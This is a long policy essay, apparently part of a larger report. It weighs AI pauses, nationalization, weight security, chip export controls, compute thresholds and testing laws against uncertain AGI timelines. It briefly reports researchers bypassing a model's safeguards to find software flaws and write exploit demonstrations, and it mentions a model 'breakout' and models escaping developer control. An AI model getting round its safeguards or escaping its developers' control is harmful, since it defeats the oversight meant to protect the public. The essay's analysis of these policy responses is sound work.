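Elmore wants an indefinite pause on training the most advanced models until it is safe to continue, which she considers sound however long AGI takes. She argues that a good plan shouldn't need revising whenever a forecast changes, and that a pause still works if progress is faster than expected because it doesn't depend on exactly how capable AI is. She also thinks it is a mistake to drop a project because it would reach its peak in 2029, since that ignores the good it would do before then and the chance that AGI comes later.

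Elmore is right that a pause would restrain AI at any level of capability, but its benefits may not outweigh its harms at every level. If AGI were otherwise 20 years away, an indefinite pause starting today would deprive people of two decades of better AI before it prevented any AGI. It could still be worthwhile if AI short of AGI were dangerous enough, or if governments would never get another chance to stop. Elmore's confidence seems to depend partly on the danger being close, since she wrote in April 2025 that AI was "basically already there" and that the risk had been too near for at least two years.

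Scher and colleagues make a more detailed case for stopping early. Their proposed treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for anything above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used about four times the treaty's maximum. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still make specialized systems such as self-driving cars, but progress toward more capable general AI would stop, potentially for decades.

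Inspectors would track AI chips and monitor any group of them equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also ban some AI research. Without that ban, if better algorithms kept cutting the computation needed by a factor of three each year, after 10 years someone could train an equally capable model with about 1/59,000 of the computation, and inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers.

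Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these costs because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. They also have several reasons for not waiting until AI is closer to being dangerous:

- Nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous abilities, so a government that waits for the last safe moment may miss it.
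- Once a dangerous model exists, it isn't enough to control training. Governments must also control who can run it, which is more intrusive.
- Chips will spread to more places, and governments may build secret facilities.

The last reason is the most important one if AGI is far away, because it means waiting makes a treaty harder to enforce even in years when AI isn't dangerous. It is a good argument for locating chips and developing inspection methods soon, but not for halting the training of ordinary models soon, unless governments couldn't get an agreement to track chips without also agreeing to stop using them.

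The unpredictability of dangerous abilities is a better argument for an immediate halt. Even Ord sees about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so people who expect AGI late can't dismiss an early halt just by citing their median estimate. They can say that, on his figures, a five-year halt would have about a four-in-five chance of ending before transformative AI would otherwise have arrived. Scher and colleagues would reply that the halt should then continue. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

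### Why the AI Futures Project's members disagree

The *AI 2027* team is confident that the United States should slow down aggressively once AI reaches roughly the level of its "Automated Coder" milestone, when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Members' median forecasts for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think an aggressive slowdown starting today would clearly be good on average, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. They attribute this disagreement partly to their different forecasts.

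According to the team, starting a slowdown early mostly lengthens the time before the Automated Coder and does less to lengthen the takeoff after it. Whether that is good depends on where most of the risk lies. The team also says an early start may use up some of the American lead, unless better security makes up for it.

The other considerations favor starting early. A government that plans to wait for the milestone may change its mind, or may not agree that AI has reached it until AI is well past it. Slowing down now would set a precedent, and officials would learn how to do it better. But a small pilot would give them much of that practice without an aggressive slowdown. All the members want such a pilot to begin immediately, perhaps with a rule that companies use 5–20% of their computing power for safety research.

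The government could also wait more safely if it could start a slowdown quickly. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down with almost no preparation, although preparing would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. An unprepared international slowdown would be much more expensive, and each country might have to turn off most of its AI chips for a while.

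Their reasoning implies that people who expect the Automated Coder in the late 2030s should usually oppose an aggressive slowdown today, even if they agree about how dangerous AI will be. Starting now would mean about ten more years of restrictions before the milestone, and the time gained would come while AI was still of limited help to safety researchers. They could still support the pilot if it stayed cheap enough to run for a decade.

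## Nationalization, lab lockdown and chip export controls over a long race

A government that expects AGI within three years may try to win the race instead of slowing it down. It could take over AI development, isolate its researchers to guard against spying, and ban chip sales to its main rival. These measures suit a short race because the rival has little time to adapt and the officials who start them will probably still be in charge at the end. Over ten or twenty years, the rival can build substitutes for the chips, the officials will be replaced, and small yearly losses of efficiency will add up.

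A lead won early may also be gone by the time AGI arrives. In a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and to keep its long-term options open. Nationalization closes off more of those options than any other measure in this section.

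### The case for one government project

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues for a government project partly because he thinks a private company probably couldn't protect its models if stealing them became the top priority of Chinese intelligence. He also wants a single chain of command, because a company that built superintelligence might give its chief executive the power to overthrow the government, whereas courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the US military. A single project could also delay a training run for safety without an American competitor overtaking it.

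*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the American project could move faster and extend its lead by absorbing other developers.

Aschenbrenner would move a core team of a few hundred researchers to a secure location. Private companies would develop civilian uses of superintelligence once the initial danger had passed, much as Boeing applied what it learned from building bombers to the 707. He expects that danger to last a few years. If the project began in 2028 and superintelligence arrived in 2040, companies could wait more than 12 years for the best models.

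The cost of a long government project is probably a smaller problem than it looks. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of American GDP at their peaks, or about $100 billion a year today, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. At that rate, a three-year project would cost $300 billion and a 15-year project $1.5 trillion. But investors had already committed roughly as much per year to Stargate, a private data-center venture, so public money would partly replace private investment.

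### What happens after the first few years

Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging the companies into one project puts it six months ahead because it can pool their chips, but that bureaucracy and the loss of competition make its research 10% slower than the companies' would have been. After two years the project is still more than three months ahead of where the companies would have been. After five years it has lost the whole gain, and after 15 it is a year behind.

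Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers both effects without concluding which is larger. It also warns that China might respond by centralizing its own AI development and trying harder to steal American models. Centralization may be less likely than this suggests. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) argues that Beijing can already steer its labs through procurement, licensing and access to computing power, and that seizing a lab could drive away its best researchers. China could still speed up its AI development without nationalizing its labs.

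Forethought tentatively concludes that centralizing AI development in one project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing companies have experts who could expose wrongdoing at one another, but with a single project, few outsiders would know enough to notice if someone had secretly made its AI loyal to themselves. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else.

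A government could try to fix this by letting other companies sell access to the project's models, or by making the project publish its risk analyses. But a later government could cancel these safeguards, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive. The longer the project runs, the more governments have a chance to cancel them. A project that began in 2027 and built AGI in 2037 would run through parts of four presidential terms. If each term carried an independent 10% chance that the president would discard the safeguards, the chance of losing them at some point would be 34%.

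Aschenbrenner says he wants government involvement whichever administration is in power. That is easier to accept for one administration, whose faults people can see, than for three more that voters haven't chosen yet. He would reply that the alternative is trusting unelected chief executives. This objection is serious if one company is about to pull far ahead, but much weaker in a long race where several companies stay close together and sell similar models.

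Nuclear energy shows that government control adopted for a sprint can outlast it. The American government began a full-scale effort to build an atomic bomb in December 1941 and had one in less than four years. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the wartime plants, laboratories and staff. Congress didn't let private companies own reactors until 1954, or the nuclear fuel in them until 1964.

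According to an opinion piece summarized by OODA Loop, electricity could have become almost free if the commission had not put weapons first. That is hard to believe, since reactors are expensive to build whoever owns them. The dates are better evidence, and they suggest that a government that takes over AI for an emergency may keep it for years afterward. By then the private companies would have lost their research teams, so there might be nobody ready to take it back.

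Some people want public ownership for reasons that have nothing to do with a race. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes running the companies' research like the national laboratories and their computing like a public utility. R Street's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* objects that even partial government ownership replaces competition and experiment with top-down plans. A public AI utility would be justified only if it served people every year, so its value doesn't depend much on when AGI arrives. It would also be nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's project, which is meant to be secret.

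His project makes sense only if AGI is close when it starts. He partly allows for this, because he expects Washington to act once scientists and officials agree that AGI is near. If progress were slower, that agreement would presumably form later. A government could prepare for that moment without spending much. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests working out in advance how to legally bring companies into a national project, because there may be no time to do it well in a crisis. Care is needed because, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out, a badly designed project could harm national security more than leaving the companies alone.

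### Are lighter forms of control easier to undo?

In 2026 the US government obtained some control over AI companies without owning them. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyberdefense. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either one. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. It couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

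The government was worried about a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it also reports that government testers found its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

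On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group that included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, after 18 days. This restriction was far easier to undo than a merger of the leading labs would be. Anthropic still existed, its competitors had kept working, and customers regained access to their models the next day.

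But some of the effects lasted. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and a large allocation of computing power. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the administration's request. Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that investors still had to consider the risk that the government would turn Anthropic's models off again.

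Anthropic got little protection from the voluntary testing that the June 2 executive order encourages. It had already completed testing with the government before the release, according to the Daily Sabah report. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, calls the June actions a de facto licensing scheme. Companies can't easily comply with such a scheme when it has no written standard, and there is no statute for Congress to repeal.

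The Cairo Review expects this kind of control to grow through a series of crises. First the government asks for information and tests. Then it makes some releases conditional on its approval. Later the military and intelligence agencies depend on the models, and officials demand guaranteed access. Each dispute exposes a gap in the government's authority, and officials usually respond by asking for more authority. The government could reverse any one of these steps fairly easily, but after ten years it would have to reverse many at once, against the wishes of agencies that relied on them.

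The short-term benefit can also be small. IFP expected Chinese organizations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Mythos widely by the end of 2026. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reports that experts soon realized other companies, including Chinese ones, had such abilities or soon would. A few months' delay could still be useful if defenders spend it fixing software, but the June order also took the models away from defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described their frustration.

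Repeated interruptions would do more damage than a single one. The Cairo Review argues that foreign governments and companies may turn to Chinese open models because Washington can't switch those off. Few customers will rebuild their systems over an 18-day outage, but many might if one happened every year or two.

ARI wants a clearly defined procedure for restricting a model's release in the most serious cases, and Anthropic has also asked for a durable and transparent process. A written procedure would probably last longer than an improvised one, which is a drawback for anyone who doesn't want the government to have this power at all. But with a written procedure, companies would know what they had to fix, and courts would have a standard to hold officials to.

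### Protecting models without isolating researchers

A lab lockdown usually combines protection against theft with strict limits on researchers. These have very different costs over a long race.

Protecting model weights is worthwhile now. IFP says that well-resourced state hackers can already steal them and that AI companies can't stop it. A thief gets the model without paying to train it and can then use it to help build the next one. IFP wants the government to write security guidelines for the companies and build a prototype data center that meets one of the two highest levels on RAND's security scale. It cites RAND's estimates of $37–50 million for a small trial and $277–345 million for a larger version. Spread over ten years, the larger version would cost at most $35 million a year, plus operating costs.

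Such a center could also hold new models during testing, which would reduce the risk of another breakout like OpenAI's in July 2026. That benefit doesn't depend on AGI arriving soon or on China trying to steal anything. Winter and Bullock favor voluntary standards for physical security and cybersecurity throughout the AI supply chain, which would cost companies less than a military-style lockdown.

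A company doesn't have to guard the same weights forever, because old models become cheaper to match. IFP says the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling by a factor of at least ten each year. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train in 2027 would cost about $1 million to match in 2030. At the threefold rate that MIRI's researchers cite, it would cost $37 million. Either way, stealing the old weights soon loses most of its value. The newest weights always need protection, though, and the same secure building can protect each new generation.

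Isolating the researchers would be harder to sustain over a long race. Besides the clearances and monitoring, Aschenbrenner expects them to work in secure government rooms and have less freedom to leave. People might accept this for two years, as many scientists did during the Second World War, but 15 years would be most of a career. The best researchers could choose other work, and many foreign-born ones might never get a clearance. Clark's warning that labs might eventually abandon extreme security therefore becomes more worrying the longer the race lasts, because a lab that gave up all of it in frustration could end up easier to steal from.

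Secrecy has a similar problem. A research idea may give a company an advantage for only a few months before others find it, but a ban on publishing would keep information from outside researchers every year it was in force. Outside researchers already lack some of this information. Much recent progress comes from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and IFP says people outside the companies still don't understand well how far this method can go. University researchers can't easily study the safety of methods they know little about.

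The leading companies already publish much less than they used to, so a formal ban would add less secrecy than it would have in 2020. It would also make the decline in publishing harder to reverse. Delaying publication might be enough even for many of the breakthroughs that IFP would keep from foreign rivals. If Chinese companies are about eight months behind, an idea published after a year would often give them little they hadn't already worked out or copied.

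### How much time export controls buy

Export controls are meant to preserve the American lead by slowing China down. Since 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. IFP estimates that the United States now has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and that this gives it a lead of around eight months.

The lead is much smaller than the computing gap because algorithms keep improving. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, a country with a tenth as much can train an equally good model about a year later, provided it has the same algorithms. Tighter controls have limited effects for the same reason. IFP thinks they could raise the computing advantage from 10 times to well over 100 times but would add only several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training models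 on the outputs of American models might add another seven months. IFP says the total lead could exceed two years in the best case.

IFP's strongest point is that the current controls leak. The United States and its allies make 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but American organizations have access to only ten times as much as Chinese ones. IFP blames the difference on approved sales of powerful chips such as Nvidia's H200, smuggling, orders that foreign factories may be filling for Chinese front companies, and cloud services that let Chinese companies rent American chips abroad. According to the White House, the company behind China's best model, Kimi K3, trained it on Nvidia chips in Thailand. Stopping these leaks could bring quick results, which is a good reason to tighten controls if AGI is only a few years away.

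Ord worries about what happens after that. By 2035, he points out, China will have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. It might even be ahead. He writes that the White House considered this possibility when it drafted the controls but focused on shorter timelines. He also notes that China may have invaded Taiwan by then, which would cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. In that case, an independent chip industry would be especially valuable to China.

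A ban on selling chips to China gives Huawei, the country's main maker of AI chips, customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, while a ban on selling chip-making machines makes it harder for Huawei's suppliers to produce enough chips for them. IFP therefore supports the MATCH Act, a bill that would extend controls on an important type of lithography machine to all of China. IFP says that even China's limited output has depended on American and allied machines. Over 10 or 15 years, however, a ban on machines also encourages China to learn to make its own.

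### Signs that the controls are backfiring

The evidence so far favors the controls. After four years under them, China makes only 1–2% as much AI computing power as the United States and its allies, according to IFP. IFP also says China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2025, so a lack of electricity doesn't explain the gap.

Kimi K3's developer also apparently preferred American chips for training, even though it had to rent them abroad. If leading Chinese companies started training their best models on Huawei chips while they could still rent Nvidia's, that would suggest that China no longer needed American chips and that Ord's worry was coming true.

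The growth rate of Chinese production matters more than its current size. The table starts with a 75-fold American and allied production advantage in 2026, the middle of IFP's range, and shows how it would change if Chinese output grew faster. The growth rates are invented.

| Yearly growth of Chinese output relative to American and allied output | Advantage in 2028 | Advantage in 2035 | Advantage in 2040 |
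|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No faster | 75 times | 75 times | 75 times |
| 20% faster | 52 times | 15 times | 6 times |
| 50% faster | 33 times | 2 times | China leads by about 4 times |

In every row the United States is still far ahead in 2028, so someone who expects AGI by then can mostly ignore the danger of backfiring. But at the highest growth rate the advantage disappears around 2037, so someone who expects AGI in 2040 can't ignore that danger.

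Chip export controls will have backfired only if, when AGI arrives, the extra Chinese production they caused outweighs the computing power they kept out of China. Fast growth in China's chip industry wouldn't prove this, because China might have built the industry anyway. The Cairo Review describes reducing dependence on foreign technology as an official Chinese goal. Without controls, China could also have bought American chips while building its own industry.

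Recent changes in American policy offer a rough test of whether the chip ban helped Huawei. Dubach found that export controls had loosened by May 2026, for example through the H200 sales. If Chinese companies respond by buying fewer Huawei chips and Huawei's expansion slows, the ban was probably helping Huawei. If Huawei keeps growing just as fast, Beijing's own policy is probably the main cause, and selling more American chips would give China extra computing power without weakening its chip industry. The origin of Huawei's chipmaking equipment also matters, because Washington can later restrict output that depends on American and allied equipment, but not output from Chinese equipment.

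The blog Noahpinion republished IFP's proposals as *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. "Low-regret" describes the secure data center much better than the chip ban, which could leave the United States worse off if AGI comes late. Controls on chip-making machines are a better choice for a long race, at least while China still depends on foreign machines. Once China can make its own, those controls will do little to slow it, and American companies will have lost customers they may never get back.

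## Dates, compute thresholds and capability tests in AI safety law

A safety law can go out of date as easily as a chip ban, and how soon it does depends largely on what triggers its rules. Legislators have mostly written rules that apply from a set date to companies whose revenue or training compute exceeds a set amount. The main alternative is a capability test, which would apply a rule once a model could do something specific, such as help a novice make a pathogen.

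A date is easy to understand but isn't tied to what AI can do. A rule that starts in 2030 is too late if AGI arrives in 2028. If AGI arrives in 2040, companies may spend ten years following a rule written for the wrong technology. Training compute is a better guide to what a model can do, and a company can estimate it before training starts, so a government can act in advance. But it becomes a worse guide every year. A good capability test would be as useful in 2040 as in 2028, but nobody can run it until the model exists, and nobody has written one for some of the most worrying abilities.

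### The thresholds in current laws and bills

Laws measure training computation in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Most American legal texts set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

| Law or bill | Computation | Money threshold for the heavier duties | Start | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million a year | January 2026 | Yearly advice to the Legislature |
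| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million a year | January 2027 | A state office can write rules |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | August 2025 | The European Commission can change the threshold |
| FRONTIER Act (not passed) | 10²⁶ | Both revenue and AI spending | Safety frameworks due a year after enactment | The Commerce Department can raise the thresholds |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The company can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. CSIS lists this power to designate models as one of the main differences from the American bills. Because of this power, the European law is already partly a capability rule.

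The FRONTIER Act sets two thresholds based on revenue and AI development spending, both measured over three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objects to the requirement that a company meet both conditions. A start-up that had spent $12 billion but earned only $40 million wouldn't even count as large. It would have to publish model reports and disclose incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit.

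King would apply the heaviest duties to any company that passed either of the "very large" thresholds. This correction matters most if AGI comes soon, because investors might fund a company to build AGI without selling anything first, but few would do so for 15 years.

### A worked example of an aging threshold

Suppose a model dangerous enough to regulate takes 10²⁷ operations to train in 2026, ten times the American threshold. The table shows how that number falls if training becomes three times more efficient each year, the rate MIRI's researchers cite, or ten times more efficient, which IFP thinks is possible.

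| Year | Operations needed if efficiency triples each year | Operations needed if it grows tenfold each year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2026 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 2030 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 10²³ |
| 2036 | 1.7 × 10²² | 10¹⁷ |

At the threefold rate, the model falls below the American threshold after 2.1 years and the European one after 4.2. At the tenfold rate, it does so after one year and two years respectively. The tenfold rate presumably can't last a decade, because the last figure in the table, 10¹⁷ operations, is implausibly low. A good home computer could do that many in under an hour. Even at the threefold rate, someone could train the 2026 model in 2036 with less than a five-thousandth of the computation needed for SB 53 to apply.

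A lower threshold delays the problem only briefly. The EU's is a tenth of the American figure, which adds only about two years if efficiency triples annually. To keep up with efficiency gains, the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁶ operations to about 1.7 × 10²¹ by 2036. OpenAI used roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, so the law would cover models trained with far less compute than GPT-3, including many harmless ones.

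If AGI arrives in 2028, a compute threshold written in 2026 will probably still cover the models that matter most, because the leading companies will train with as much computation as they can get. If it arrives in 2038, the threshold may still cover the leading companies but miss many others that could build something dangerous.

### Up, down, or a different test

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, requires the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review its thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary must set them to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, accounting for advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. But the Under Secretary may only raise the thresholds. As training gets more efficient, smaller models can present the same risk, and the Under Secretary would have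 to cover them without being able to lower the thresholds.

Raising the threshold could still make sense. Cheaper chips will let more companies train with 10²⁶ operations, and many of their models will be unremarkable by then. Defenders will also have had years to prepare for anything a 2026 model could do. The threshold should rise with the newest and strongest models if they are the main source of danger, but it should fall if the danger comes from a fixed ability, such as designing a pathogen. Legislators writing in 2026 can't know which will matter more in 2036, so it makes little sense to let the threshold move in only one direction. If an Under Secretary raised it in 2029 and wanted to lower it again in 2031, Congress would apparently have to act.

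King wants Congress to allow changes in both directions. He would also cover any model that scored high enough on one of several benchmarks, even if it took little computation to train. The Commerce Department would choose and update the benchmarks. This would cover efficient models that fall below the computation threshold, provided the department replaced outdated benchmarks.

LawAI, the institute where Winter and Bullock work, recommends computation as an initial filter and capability tests as a complement. This keeps costs low because most developers would never have to take the tests. But the filter also becomes outdated. If only models above 10²⁶ operations get tested, an efficient but dangerous model below that figure never will be. A filter set at a hundredth of the computation that a dangerous model currently requires would need lowering after about four years at the threefold rate.

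Legislators had considered moving to capabilities before. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill in the U.S. Congress that never passed, started from the same 10²⁶ operations but would have required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, based on models' ability to create chemical, biological and similar dangers. This approach depends on AI advancing slowly enough for Congress to receive, debate and vote on each recommendation.

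### Europe moves its dates

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024 and was due to take effect in stages over three years. Its bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models in August 2025. The Commission could fine those developers from August 2026. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, were due to start at the same time, and rules for AI inside regulated products, like medical devices, a year later.

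Companies were supposed to follow technical standards to comply with the high-risk rules, but the standards were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules for listed uses apply six months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and the rules for products twelve months after that confirmation. If the standards weren't ready, the rules would start anyway on December 2, 2027, for listed uses and August 2, 2028, for products.

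The European Parliament and the member states kept those two final dates and dropped the link to readiness. Companies now know exactly when they must comply, and neither a slow standards committee nor a reluctant Commission can postpone the rules further. But the rules can't start sooner if the standards are finished early, and they could take effect before good standards exist, in which case legislators may face the same choice again.

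The delay barely affects the parts of the Act that deal most directly with AGI, since it left the duties for the most advanced general-purpose models in place. It still shows that a fixed date can be badly timed. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, the month when the first of the delayed rules take effect. If AGI arrives in 2037 instead, having workable standards will matter much more than a 16-month delay.

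The Commission's original idea suited an uncertain date better than either a fixed start or an open-ended wait, because the rules could start early and could not be postponed indefinitely. However, it depended on an honest judgment of readiness, and the Commission would have made that judgment while under pressure to delay.

### A test that companies can skip if the government is late

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the most capable models undergo a government evaluation before public release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, would run the evaluation and recommend safeguards, but it couldn't block a release. If CAISI missed its legal deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, developers could "deploy without penalty."

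The duty would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. OpenAI doesn't say when that would be or who would decide. The rule therefore depends on the government's capacity both to take effect and to be applied to each model. Khan (2026), in a critique also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that the requirement binds only in proportion to what CAISI can do.

Suppose CAISI can evaluate 12 models a year and companies want to release 20. Eight of them, or 40%, would be released untested. Congress could easily halve CAISI's budget during an uneventful decade. If CAISI could then evaluate only six models a year, the untested share would rise to 70% without any vote to weaken the testing law.

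OpenAI has a reasonable motive for wanting the deadline. Without one, an understaffed office could hold back useful products indefinitely, and with the same numbers the queue would grow by eight models a year. An administration that disliked a company could also delay its models on purpose. If AGI were far away, the yearly losses from such delays would be a strong objection to mandatory testing.

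The deadline does the most harm if AGI comes soon. CAISI would have had little time to recruit, so the duty might not have begun, and the model that most needed testing would probably be the hardest to test on time. The rule also covers only public releases, so a company could automate much of its research with an unreleased model without being subject to it. OpenAI proposes separate periodic assessments that would cover such internal use, but CAISI would first have to develop the methods and certify the assessors.

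Khan is more worried about the order of events. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once a federal framework is in place. Congress could do that in one vote, but the testing system would take years to build, and Khan warns that a country could lose the old rules before the new ones work. SB 53, for example, already has penalties and working definitions. If AGI arrived in 2028, the gap between the old rules and working new ones might cover the whole period that mattered. If it arrived in 2038, the gap would probably have closed long before and would matter little.

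A better fallback would use those outside assessors. When CAISI ran out of time, a developer could release a minor update freely but would need a certified assessor's report for a model clearly more capable than any tested before. A fixed date like the EU's would also prevent indefinite delay, because testing would begin then whether or not CAISI considered itself ready.

### What "imminent" does to a law

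In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic proposed a regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, according to Khan, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed tests. But the draft bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, set a much harder condition.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaked bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was both foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to reach SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

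*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

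An imminence test is reasonable for a danger that appears suddenly, such as a model caught helping someone prepare an attack, but it works badly for one that accumulates. Suppose a model, through its many users and copies, creates a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year. The chance is 18% over ten years, which most people would find intolerable, but only about 0.5% over the next 90 days. A government lawyer would struggle to persuade a judge that a disaster was imminent, and would have no better case a year later, because the yearly chance would be the same.

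The danger might also grow gradually. If each new model took over slightly more of a company's research than the last, no single release would look like the moment to intervene. Similarly, a hundred cyberattacks costing $50 million each would do $5 billion of damage, but if the law counts each incident separately, none would come near $1 billion.

The FRONTIER Act also lets the Secretary of Commerce act only against an "imminent catastrophic risk," but it defines that phrase loosely, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." A catastrophic risk is in turn a foreseeable and material risk of harm on that scale. The risk must exist now or soon, but the harm could be years away. Read literally, the definition would let the Secretary restrict a model today because of a material chance that it causes a disaster in 2035. A court may well refuse to read it that way, since "imminent" would then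 add almost nothing. Congress could settle this with one sentence stating whether slowly building risks count.

The procedure differs too. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office explains that the Secretary can issue a provisional order lasting 45 days and then a final one lasting 90, which can be renewed only on a new finding. The company can demand a hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. The restriction can therefore take effect before the government has to defend it, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to win its case first. If AI were improving very fast, a court case might outlast the period in which blocking the model would help.

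Short orders protect well against abuse, but they suit brief emergencies. Keeping a dangerous model restricted for two years would take the provisional order and then eight final ones, each with its own finding. A new Secretary who didn't believe in the danger could end the restriction by not issuing the next order.

The bill also has a standard that doesn't depend on imminence. Every six months, licensed private verifiers would judge whether each of the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough that its models' benefits outweigh it. A developer could fail that test over a gradual danger long before the danger was imminent. But the verifier is required to refer a failing model to the Secretary only if the risk is imminent. A law meant to last into the 2030s needs some response between a critical report and an emergency order, such as a binding deadline for the developer to fix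 the problem.

Anthropic has good reason to want a strict standard after the June shutdown of two of its models, since a later administration might use a looser one against companies it disliked. After the leak, Anthropic promised to rewrite the provisions that override state law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, that the draft left out some of what the company wants in law. Cimino wrote that some of the company's ideas about pacing were too new to have been turned into legislative language.

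Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security and on the risks of automated AI research. But the draft never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe. If it also displaced state laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

### Sunsets, reviews and delegated updates

A sunset clause ends a provision on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the draft's federal rules were the best anyone had proposed but judged the bill harmful overall because it overrode state laws so broadly. The FRONTIER Act overrides a narrower set of state laws, those on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but its override has no end date.

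Whether the earlier draft or the FRONTIER Act is worse depends on when AGI arrives. Had Congress passed the earlier draft in 2026, states couldn't have regulated AI development until 2029, and AGI arrives in those years on short timelines. If AGI came in 2036, states would have had seven years to regulate it again. The FRONTIER Act leaves states more freedom now, but if its federal rules became outdated, states still couldn't replace them in 2036.

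Sunset clauses are a good way to end powers that are burdensome or easy to abuse, but a bad way to keep a light safety duty up to date, because Congress passes few laws and a useful rule may lapse. The Great American AI Act draft included a section to extend one such law that was about to expire, a 2015 act on sharing information about cyberattacks.

Scheduled reviews avoid that danger because the old rule stays in force while officials consider a new one. Their weakness, as in California, is that officials don't have to act on them. The FRONTIER Act at least requires the Under Secretary to publish each decision on the thresholds, with reasons, which would give critics something to challenge.

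Reviews can also be too slow. If they happen every two years and a new threshold takes at least 180 days to come into effect, the computation needed for a given ability could fall almost sixteenfold between one adjustment and the next, assuming it falls threefold a year. It would be better to hold reviews annually and to require an early one if a small model does something unexpected.

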